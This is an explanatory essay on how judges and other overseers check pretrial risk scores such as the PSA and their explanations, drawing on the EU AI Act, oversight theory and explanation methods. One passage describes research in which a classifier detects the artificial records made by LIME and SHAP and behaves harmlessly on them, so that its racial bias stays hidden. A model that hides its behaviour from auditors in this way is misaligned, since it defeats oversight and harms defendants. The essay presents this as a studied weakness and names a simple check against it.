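# What makes a human overseer competent to check algorithmic recommendations and their explanations in courts

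## Risk scores, explanations and the people who check them

A risk assessment instrument turns recorded facts about a defendant into a score for how likely the person is to miss court or be arrested again. Courts in the United States use such instruments in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) cites a national scan in which about two thirds of the surveyed counties reported using one before trial. An overseer, who may be a judge, a pretrial officer or another reviewer, has to check the score and can depart from it. Courts adopt these tools on the understanding that this check works.

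The information a judge has when checking a risk score varies by court. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe the first bail decision after an arrest in four Utah counties where they ran a trial. The judge held no hearing and heard from neither side. An online file contained the charges and a sworn statement of a paragraph or two, almost always from the arresting officer. The judge could also search the defendant's criminal history. In some cases the file included a risk report with scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. From this information, the judge decided whether the officer had probable cause for the arrest, and then chose between release without cash bail, low cash bail, high cash bail, and detention with no chance to post bail. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, have more information because they hold a hearing. *Does AI help humans make better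 decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains that they choose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. Even so, bail decisions usually take only a few minutes, according to *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021).

Suppose the report recommends cash bail. The record behind it may wrongly list a missed hearing, or it may be accurate but omit the most important fact, such as a threat described in the officer's statement. The tool may also predict poorly for this type of case. Even if the facts and the prediction are sound, the judge may still object to the recommendation because local officials set the cutoff between release and bail at a different point than the judge would.

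### The Public Safety Assessment

The report in the Utah files came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use. The foundation now called Arnold Ventures funded its development. According to Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, the tool is based on data from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. Its nine inputs are age and eight items of criminal history, including whether the current charge is violent. Each input adds points to one or more of three totals. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, publishes the points in full, and the table below follows APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

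| Recorded fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
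| Missed hearing in the past two years | 2 (4 if two or more) | 1 (2 if two or more) | – |
| Older missed hearing | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Fixed bands then convert the totals for missing court and for a new arrest into separate scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. The violence total produces only a yes-or-no flag, which appears when the total reaches four points.

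An overseer who knows the scoring table can see which entries are worth checking by phone. For example, a 30-year-old arrested for shoplifting has one misdemeanor conviction, has served no time, and missed one hearing last year. The conviction and the missed hearing add up to three points for missing court, which the bands convert to a score of 4, and two points for a new arrest, which convert to a score of 2. If a clerk enters the missed hearing twice, the totals rise to five and three points, and the scores to 5 and 3. If the clerk instead enters a false pending charge, the score for missing court stays at 4, because three and four points share a band, but the new-arrest score rises from 2 to 4.

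In *Retrospective Study for the Use of the Arnold Public Safety Assessment*, Joy (2023) found that the PSA performed poorly for felony defendants in Vermont, and pointed to incomplete criminal records as a likely reason. States differ in how much they record, and official data probably missed some failures to appear.

Officials turn the scores into advice for judges through a local decision-making framework, a formula or grid that matches each combination of scores to a recommendation. Under the Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, the duplicated hearing would move the shoplifter from release level 1 to level 2. The City of New Orleans grid raises a defendant's risk level by one step whenever the violence flag is present. Lovins and Magnuson (2026) report in *Evidence to Move Forward* that judges in Multnomah County, Oregon,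 use the scores only to decide how closely to monitor people on conditional release. The same scores can therefore lead to different advice in different counties, and research on prediction cannot show which county is right.

APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* now recommends that courts replace the older frameworks with a "release conditions matrix," which judges use only after deciding to release a defendant and which never proposes detention or money bail. APPR also tells courts not to raise the level automatically for serious charges. Its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges that this is awkward when someone with no record faces a first-degree violent charge, because that person will score very low. Local officials may add guidance for such cases, but the judge still has to weigh the gravity of the charge, what the lawyers and any victims report, and the defendant's work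 and housing.

The best reason to have a human overseer is that the judge can see facts the algorithm doesn't have. This private information is also a source of error. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) gives expressions of remorse as an example of a case-specific fact outside the data, and demeanour as an example of a vivid but weakly informative cue. Remorse and demeanour can be hard to tell apart in a courtroom.

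### Simple tools and opaque ones

Most instruments in use are, like the PSA, simple statistical point systems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world use of advanced machine learning in this field. Pennsylvania's parole board uses a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. The best-known proprietary instrument, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), is probably not much more complicated than the PSA, since outside attempts to reconstruct it suggest it is close to a weighted sum. But its maker, Equivant, has published little about how it works, and the R Street Institute (2023), a think tank, could list only categories of input, including criminal history, substance use, family and employment.

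A defence lawyer can recompute a PSA score by hand in a minute. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid staff to score by hand, to avoid human error, but they also require every report to show the result for each of the nine factors, so anyone can repeat the sum. The arithmetic for COMPAS may be no harder, but outsiders don't have the weights. A random forest or a large language model has no short table of points to publish. Research on the PSA therefore concerns overseers who have about the easiest explanation they are likely to get. Overseers of more complex AI will probably do no better at catching errors, and may do worse.

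### What accuracy means for one defendant

The obvious measure of a tool, the share of its predictions that come true, misleads when the outcome is rare. If fewer than 5% of defendants offend again, a tool that never predicts an offence is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers mostly report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. Pick at random one person who missed court and one who did not, and call their scores A and B. Then

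AUC = P(A > B) + ½ P(A = B),

that is, the chance that the person who missed court has the higher score, with ties counting half. A coin flip would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The review by Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues covered 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report its AUC values as running from 0.64 to 0.73. So the tools put such a pair in the right order roughly two times in three.

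Verbal labels for these figures are not much help because they differ between scales. An AUC of 0.63 is "acceptable" on the scale Lovins and Magnuson use and "poor" on the one Severson and colleagues use.

An AUC is also of little use to a judge assessing one defendant, since a judge never has to guess which of two defendants will miss court. The outcomes of earlier defendants with the same score are more useful. In the 10,872 New Mexico felony cases that Severson and colleagues analysed, 90% of people with the lowest score for missing court appeared as required, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest. Of the people with a 6, the highest score for a new arrest, 59.6% had no new arrest or charge, so a judge who took a 6 to mean "will offend again" would be wrong in most cases.

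Such rates vary by place. At the top score of 6, about 68% of people in Multnomah County had no new jail booking, while the figure in the Calaveras County grid is 47%. The definitions and samples differ, but a judge still needs local numbers to know what a 6 means. The rates also describe only people whom courts released. Nobody can observe how detained people would have behaved if released, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

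The violence flag is the weakest part of the tool. In Multnomah County its AUC was 0.524, partly because the flag is yes-or-no, so most pairs of people tie. Still, only 10.1% of flagged people had a new booking for a violent offence, compared with 5.8% of unflagged people. The county had already chosen to leave the flag out of the reports that judges receive.

Even a perfect forecast would not settle how much risk is too much or what cash bail would change. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that whether a 35% chance of a new arrest counts as "high" is a value choice, and whoever sets the cut-off makes that choice for every later defendant. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene, whereas the judge needs to know what difference cash bail would make. Some high-risk defendants would behave no differently under bail, and a few might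 do worse.

### Relying on advice well and badly

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output, or to stop looking for other evidence, because a machine produced it. It leads to two types of error. An overseer commits an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, as when a judge follows a recommendation to supervise a shoplifter more closely that was wrong because a clerk had entered a hearing twice. An overseer commits an error of omission by missing a problem that the tool did not flag, as when a judge sees no violence flag in the report, reads no further, and misses the threat to a witness mentioned in the officer's statement. Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards because the file contains no wrong advice.

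Over-reliance means following wrong advice for any reason. A judge might do this because of automation bias, lack of time, or fear of blame after releasing someone with a high score. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and assessing it requires a series of cases. The override rate alone is not enough, because a judge who overrides a third of all recommendations may be discerning or may be choosing almost at random.

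It is not always clear what makes a decision right. If a defendant has a 90% chance of appearing in court, a recommendation to release is sound, but one in ten such defendants will still miss court. Ben-Michael and colleagues judge a decision by how the defendant would behave if released without cash bail. That standard is workable over hundreds of cases, where luck averages out, but it shows very little about whether a single override was right.

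### Three jobs of checking

Calls for human oversight of risk scores tend to run together three jobs that need different skills.

Checking a recommendation means asking whether it suits this defendant. The overseer compares the nine entries with the record, looks for important facts outside them, and considers whether the local grid's recommendation is sensible. This is the judge's job, but the pretrial officer who prepares the report can do part of it. So can a defence lawyer, for example by asking the client whether an old charge is still pending. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin argue that courts must disclose the scoring to the defendant and allow a challenge to its accuracy. Under Utah's paper procedure, no defence lawyer took part in the first decision, so at that stage it was up to the judge to notice a wrong entry.

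Checking an explanation is a narrower task. An explanation is information about why a system gave an output, such as the points that each factor added, and it is faithful if it matches what the system computed. A clerk or a lawyer can check this for the PSA by adding up the points, but checking it for a machine-learning model takes a technical specialist with access to the model. A faithful explanation can still accompany a bad recommendation. The shoplifter's report would correctly show four points for two missed hearings, and the points would add up, but the shoplifter missed only one hearing.

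Auditing means testing the system over many cases, which is work for researchers, court administrators and the local officials who maintain the grid. California's SB 36, which Sonoma County (2023) quotes in its validation study, requires pretrial tools to be tested for accuracy, reliability and any disparate effect by gender, race or ethnicity. Audits can reveal faults that are far too small for a judge to see in one caseload. For example, Lovins and Magnuson found that the PSA's score for missing court worked less well in felony cases (AUC 0.587) than in misdemeanor cases (0.631). But auditors are unlikely to spot one duplicated hearing in one file, and they depend on records that courts and jails may not keep properly. Severson and colleagues received data on 53,268 cases and could use about a fifth of them, largely because jail records were unreliable. Race and ethnicity were missing for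 64.6% of the remaining cases, so they could not test whether the scores worked equally well across those groups.

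## What law and theory require of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires humans to check AI in some uses. The Act does not bind the US courts that use the PSA, but it sets out what an overseer must be able to do, which gives a standard for judging how well placed a bail judge is to oversee the tool.

### What the AI Act demands

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a court bought a risk tool from a company, the company would be the provider and the court the deployer. *Article 14 Human Oversight* requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the overseer must have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies them to a risk score.

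| Article 14(4) | The overseer must be able to | Example for a risk score |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | know that the PSA's violence flag predicts poorly |
| (b) | remain aware of automation bias | keep reading the officer's statement when no flag appears |
| (c) | interpret the output correctly | know that a 6 does not mean "will offend again" |
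| (d) | disregard, override or reverse the output | release someone whom the grid would supervise closely |
| (e) | interrupt the system, for example with a stop button | suspend the tool when a data feed duplicates missed hearings |

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). The article sets no minimum for any of these, such as hours of training or a test to pass.

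Overseers also need to know how often the tool is wrong. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider's instructions to state the system's accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. The rule appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

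These duties cover only high-risk systems. The relevant list for courts is Annex III, which includes the administration of justice (Bauer 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). That entry covers tools that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. It excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that anonymises judgments. Another entry covers tools that help law enforcement authorities assess a person's risk of offending. A bail score would probably fall under one of these entries if it counts as an AI system. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the credit score of the German agency SCHUFA meets the Act's definition of AI, and the same doubt applies to a fixed table of points like the PSA. A machine-learning model would qualify much more easily.

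Article 6(3) lets a provider decide for itself that some Annex III systems are lower risk, for instance when a system is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support a decision can still steer it through automation bias, and that no authority reviews the provider's assessment beforehand. Systems that profile individuals cannot use this exception, so the problem is more likely with a tool that summarises case files than with one that scores a defendant's risk. According to Bauer, the European Commission's draft guidelines add that including a person in the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot overturn the output in practice.

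None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A system already in use before December 2027 comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

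The amendment left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened Article 4, which covers AI literacy and applies to all AI systems, whatever their risk. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the new text, they must only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers said they made the change because a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. Until December 2027, therefore, the Act requires EU courts that use AI to make some effort at training, but does not require them to appoint a competent overseer.

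### Who must counter automation bias

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that Article 14 names. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found no explanation for the choice in the legislative history. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. Its causes include tiredness, workload, training, the complexity of the task, the design of the screen and whether the overseer has to answer for the outcome. The provider controls only the screen design and the instructions.

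Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Articles 14 and 26 together oblige deployers to address automation bias to the extent that they control its causes. They call this reading plausible, but no court has to accept it. In a bail court, the company that sells the tool could rewrite the report and add a warning. The court, as the deployer, decides how many files a judge handles in a shift, whether the judge reads the officer's statement before seeing the score, and whether anyone reviews the decisions afterwards.

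They also expect some providers to treat the duty as one of giving notice, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They consider this insufficient because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A judge who has read the warning may still be too rushed to act on it, and a lighter caseload may reduce automation bias even if it doesn't make the judge more aware of it.

Such a duty would be hard to enforce. One bad decision is not enough to show automation bias, since psychologists need many decisions to detect a bias, and re-running a court's process as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical evidence. An expert could look at what the overseers were told about the bias, or check time stamps for decisions made too quickly. Legal errors are also hard to prove because the only recognised way to establish that a legal decision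 was wrong is another legal procedure, such as an appeal. In a bail decision, this problem applies fully to the choice of how much risk to accept, but less to the forecast, since a court can at least see whether a released defendant came back.

As a remedy, Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards now being drafted under the Act should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, covering all the relevant biases. They chose standards because they thought lawmakers were unlikely to amend the Act. Lawmakers did so the following year, but kept the wording on automation bias. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out that the Act also lacks provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole and on how long human oversight must last.

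Even full compliance would not guarantee that a human had meaningfully made the decision. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it, even when a person has the formal power to decide otherwise. Criminal courts work under separate data protection rules, but the same question arises about a judge who has full authority to depart from a score but almost never does.

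### Four conditions, applied to a bail judge

The Act's list mixes specific items, such as a stop button, with general ones, such as understanding the system's limits. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a more orderly account. It treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight, and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if they have four things: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

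Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A bail judge has a lot of causal power over the decision, because the judge can ignore the recommendation and release or detain the defendant. But the judge has little power over the tool, and cannot change its points, correct the criminal record or redraw the local grid. Sterz and colleagues think that in some settings, such as university admissions, being able to disregard the output is enough if the overseer can then report problems to the provider. For a judge, that would mean being able to report an error such as a duplicated hearing, so that the next judge does not receive it.

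Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what would fix it. The Utah judges are weakest here because nobody appears before them who could say that the second missed hearing never happened. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) requires overseers to understand a system's output but does not mention its input. A judge could interpret a score of 5 perfectly and still decide wrongly because the score counted one missed hearing twice. The input to COMPAS or a large language model would be even harder for the judge to check.

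A score can also reduce epistemic access. A judge who sees a high score first may anchor on it, paying more attention to the facts that fit it than to those that don't. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing the output only after the overseer has formed a view of the case. Another option is to make overseers think about a case for some time before they decide. This seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, although people accept the system less.

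Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A judge working through a long queue of similar files, with a few minutes for each, may have every legal power and still not be paying attention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in workshops where experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. These were small design workshops in a university, so they cannot show how judges behave, but the time pressure is comparable.

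Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues warn about conflicts of role when the same person uses a tool to make decisions and oversees it. A bail judge is in this position, and may also want to get through the day's cases or avoid blame for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. Having to give reasons may make a judge more careful, but if a judge must file a report only after overriding the tool, agreeing with it becomes easier than overriding it.

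Sterz and colleagues argue that competence makes an overseer more likely to meet the four conditions for effective oversight, rather than being a fifth condition itself. Without competence, they consider effective oversight unlikely or even impossible. Training and expertise therefore matter a great deal, but they cannot make up for a file whose contents the overseer cannot verify.

On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. This is awkward for courts, which may hold a judge responsible for missing an error that the judge had no means of finding. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a simulated drone crash, than those with one. These feelings don't measure what the overseers actually knew, but they suggest that overseers without real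 options may stop seeing the outcome as their own.

### The person and the organisation

*TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, makes similar demands but divides them up differently. It requires operators to have only appropriate intentions and the necessary expertise. The organisation is responsible for providing time for review, decent working conditions, training and support, while explainable decisions and a clear interface are matters of technical design. The briefing recommends explainable decisions, but it also lists the idea that explainable AI improves oversight among its "flawed assumptions". These positions are compatible if explanations are useful but not enough to make oversight work.

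The briefing also warns organisations against using the operator as someone to blame when the system fails. It cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas here the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats oversight as the work of an organisation. It separates the task layer, where people use AI to do a job, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and step in. In its medical example, radiologists who read scans with AI are in the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits their decisions is in the oversight layer. A bail judge who consults a score has a place in both. The judge uses AI to do a job, as those radiologists do, but also resembles a radiologist who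 corrects an AI-written report, whom the framework counts as a real-time overseer. A court that relies on the judge alone lacks two other kinds of oversight the framework calls for: systemic oversight, in which someone studies many cases and changes the tool, and compliance oversight, in which someone enforces the rules.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of success, each harder than the last. In a handover, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, for example when a defendant's record is unavailable and no score can be trusted. Error detection means finding inadequate outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy requires appropriate reliance, and at its best the human and the AI do better together than either would alone. A judge who catches many errors but also rejects many sound recommendations may succeed at error detection without achieving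 synergy.

### Green's objection

In 2022 Ben Green published a review of 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that such policies rely on people for oversight that the evidence suggests they often cannot provide, an objection Sterz and colleagues discuss at length. People follow wrong outputs and override accurate ones, and training and other remedies have had inconsistent effects. The policies may then do harm by legitimising flawed tools. A county that would hesitate to let a crude score decide who goes to jail may adopt it because a judge has the last word, even if nobody has shown that the judge catches its mistakes. Green wants institutions to provide evidence that people can oversee a tool before a policy relies on them to do so.

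Developers often build decision tools because human decisions are unreliable, and institutions then appoint the same people to supervise the tools.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the record is mixed. They cite cases in which human operators identified a system's errors, and research on what helps people find them. They also describe a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers that is likely to contain the right one. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise, a human chooses from the set. On some tasks this has produced more accurate decisions. They mainly argue that oversight can fail because the conditions for it were missing, which is a reason to supply those conditions before giving up on oversight.

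Corrêa and colleagues argue that a human overseer can be answerable in a way that a machine cannot, and can respond with empathy to circumstances that a fixed rule would ignore. These are good reasons to keep judges in bail decisions even if the judges don't improve accuracy. They are weaker reasons to trust a particular score, and they lose much of their force if the judge is there only to take the blame for the system's errors.

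The replies are stronger against Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms than against the claim about legitimacy. If oversight works only under certain conditions, someone has to check that those conditions are met. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, notes that a regulator can see that a deployer assigned and trained an overseer, but cannot easily see whether the overseer is able to override a bad output. Professional expertise does not guarantee effective oversight either. In a study Bauer cites of 40 clinicians working in their own field, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made when reading knee scans with AI help. We cannot tell from this figure whether the AI increased or reduced their errors overall.

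### When an overseer improves on the tool

Whether an overseer makes a tool's decisions more accurate depends on three quantities. Suppose the tool errs in a share e of cases. The overseer reverses a share h of its errors and a share f of its correct outputs. Without the overseer, the tool is right in a share 1 − e of cases. With the overseer, the right decisions are the correct outputs left alone, (1 − e)(1 − f), plus the errors reversed, e·h. The difference is

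change in accuracy = e·h − (1 − e)·f.

This illustrative formula assumes that there are only two possible decisions, so reversing a wrong one always produces the right one, and it gives all errors equal weight. The numbers below are invented.

| e | h | f | Errors fixed per 1,000 cases | Correct outputs spoiled per 1,000 cases | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 150 | 140 | +1 point |
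| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 150 | 175 | −2.5 points |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 50 | 180 | −13 points |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 | 45 | +0.5 points |

In the first two rows the overseer catches half of the tool's errors, but a small rise in f from one row to the next turns a gain into a loss. A reader couldn't tell the gain from the loss by looking at the override rates, which are 29% and 32.5%.

The overseer improves accuracy only if h/f is greater than (1 − e)/e, which means that more than half of the overrides must be right. When e is 0.3, h/f must exceed about 2.3, and when e is 0.1, it must exceed 9. The condition is harder to meet as the tool improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to override by mistake. A judge whose overrides slightly improve on a crude point system could therefore make decisions considerably less accurate when overriding a better AI system.

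The formula also shows a risk in the Act's focus on automation bias. If a warning makes overseers more suspicious of every output, raising both h and f by 0.1, accuracy falls by 4 percentage points when e is 0.3 and by 8 when e is 0.1. Laux and Ruschemeier anticipate this kind of overcorrection. They suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error in order to keep power with humans, but a wrong override still harms the defendant.

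Courts may reasonably give some errors more weight than others. If correcting a wrong output did twice as much good as changing a correct one did harm, the required ratios would halve, to about 1.2 and 4.5. Assuming only two possible decisions is also too simple for Utah, where a judge has four options and can replace one wrong decision with another. Finally, the comparison is with the tool alone, so a judge might improve on the tool and still decide less well than they would have without it.

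## How an explanation can be checked

To improve on a tool, an overseer has to tell its errors from its correct outputs. An explanation should make that easier, but it can be plausible without being faithful to how the tool produced its output. A judge who reads the explanation without testing it can assess only how plausible it sounds.

Courts may receive five kinds of explanation. For a simple tool, the court can see the full table of points. For a more complex model, the report might list the factors that mattered most, offer a counterfactual such as "with one fewer prior, the score would be low", show similar past cases, or give reasons written by a language model. Laboratory experiments examine whether explanations help people make better decisions. A simple test can often show whether an explanation accurately describes the system, which is a separate question.

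### Kentucky's point table

Between March 2011 and July 2013, Kentucky scored defendants with twelve yes-or-no questions. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) reproduces the points from research by the economist Alex Albright.

| Recorded fact | Points |
|---|---|
| New offence charged while another case is pending | 7 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address, or under 12 months in the area | 2 |
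| Active warrant for failure to appear, or an earlier failure to appear on a felony or misdemeanor charge | 2 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified, sufficient means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Earlier failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | 1 |
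| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |
| Maximum | 24 |

A total of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. A defendant with a pending case (7), an earlier failure to appear (2), a prior misdemeanor (2) and a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2) would score 13, or moderate. If nobody had verified that the defendant had enough to live on, one more point would raise the score to 14, or high. From June 2011, that point also determined whether the judge received a recommendation, because a new state law recommended release without money bail only for low and moderate scores.

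Judges saw the category but not the score. A judge who read "high" could not tell a 14 from a 24, and so could not know that the category might depend on a phone call to the defendant's employer.

A judge or defence lawyer can still check the facts using only the file. They may find that the prosecutor dropped the other case last month, or that the misdemeanor belongs to someone with the same name. The two "verified" entries need particular care, because a defendant with a steady job still gets the point if nobody has confirmed the job.

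Only someone with the table can tell which of these errors would matter. At 14 points, correcting any one of the five entries brings the defendant back to "moderate". If the defendant also has no verified address, the total is 16, and correcting the pending case is the only single correction that does so. The table also shows that some errors are harmless. Entering a missed hearing twice doesn't change the score in Kentucky, where the question is whether the defendant has ever missed one, but the same error raised the shoplifter's PSA scores.

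A reviewer needs validation data to judge whether the points are sensible, because the file and the table can't show this. These data are records of how earlier defendants with each score behaved. They could show whether people with 14 points missed court more often than people with 13, and whether a pending case deserves more than three times as many points as a missed hearing. A statistician would have to work out whether any difference was larger than chance would produce, and allow for the missing outcomes of detained defendants.

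Even a complete table can misdescribe a tool, for instance if the software still runs an older version. Recomputing some scores by hand and comparing them with the official ones would reveal this. Kentucky's judges could not have made this comparison properly even with the table, because they saw only a category, and most errors in the total don't change the category, as when a correct total of 20 and a faulty total of 14 are both reported as "high".

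### Lists of the factors that mattered

A random forest has no table of points. Programs such as LIME and SHAP try to supply something similar afterwards, by estimating how much each factor contributed to one prediction. The results are called feature attributions. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, explain, LIME makes many altered copies of a defendant's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. In symbols, it looks for the weighted sum g that minimises

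Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g).

Here f(x′) is the model's output for an altered copy x′, π(x′) gives more weight to copies that resemble the real record, and Ω(g) penalizes the use of many factors. The judge sees the weights in g, so the explanation is faithful only to the extent that g's outputs match f's for people similar to this defendant. SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide the difference between this defendant's prediction and a reference prediction among the factors.

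The choice of reference can change the explanation even when every calculation is right. For a point table, SHAP gives each factor the defendant's points minus the average points for that factor in the reference group. Suppose 60% of Kentucky defendants had a history of drug or alcohol abuse, which adds 2 points, and 10% had no verified support, which adds 1 point (both percentages are invented). For a defendant with both factors, if the reference is the average defendant, the drug history contributes 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 and the lack of support 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the lack of support ranks higher. If the reference is a defendant with no points, the contributions are 2 and 1, and the order reverses. Both lists are faithful to the table, but they compare the defendant with different references, and a judge who received only one list would not know that the ranking depends on that choice.

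Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of such assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They also warn against reading attributions as causes. For example, a large weight on unemployment does not show that a job would make the defendant more likely to come to court.

A reviewer can test an attribution by producing a second one with another method. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) did this with records of 4,937 defendants. They trained a neural network to reproduce the high-risk or low-risk label from COMPAS using seven factors, and explained its predictions with six methods. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods tended to rank the factors in opposite orders for some defendants. Of 25 data scientists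 they interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements at work. The researchers then asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Disagreement between two explanation methods is a useful warning but a poor guide to which list of reasons is right. If the methods used different references, the lists may both be faithful. If they used the same reference and the lists still point in opposite directions, a court should not cite either list as the reason for a score until a specialist has found out why. Agreement doesn't prove that the lists are right either, since two methods can share a weakness.

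LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial records, which often look different from real ones. Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness. Using data on 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, they built a classifier that labelled real defendants high risk if they were African American and low risk otherwise. They then added a program that detected artificial records and applied a harmless rule to them. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly tested the harmless rule, and their explanations made the racist classifier look unbiased.

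This attack was deliberate, but it is instructive even when no one suspects a vendor of doing the same. An auditor who ignored the explanations and counted the labels by race would have found the problem at once. That check requires the model's outputs for many real defendants but no access to its internals.

### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed using these explanations for automated decisions without revealing how the model works. Among explanations for complex models, they are the easiest to test, because the reviewer can make the change, run the system again and see whether the output changes.

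A counterfactual can pass this test and still be uninformative. For a Kentucky defendant with 14 points, any of five single changes would give a rating of "moderate". A report that mentions only the drug history is accurate, but it leaves out the unverified means of support, which may be much easier to correct. The 2017 proposal suggests offering a varied set of counterfactuals, since many can be true of one decision. Whoever chooses the set still influences which entries the defence will dispute.

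Counterfactuals also depend on assumptions that readers easily miss. Barocas (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, lists several, including that a change in the data corresponds to something in the real world and that the model stays the same over time. Even "one fewer prior" might not lower a defendant's score. Kentucky gave 2 points for any number of prior misdemeanors, so removing one of three would leave the score unchanged. Moving the 14-point defendant down to "low" would require two corrections, removing both the pending case and one of the 2-point entries.

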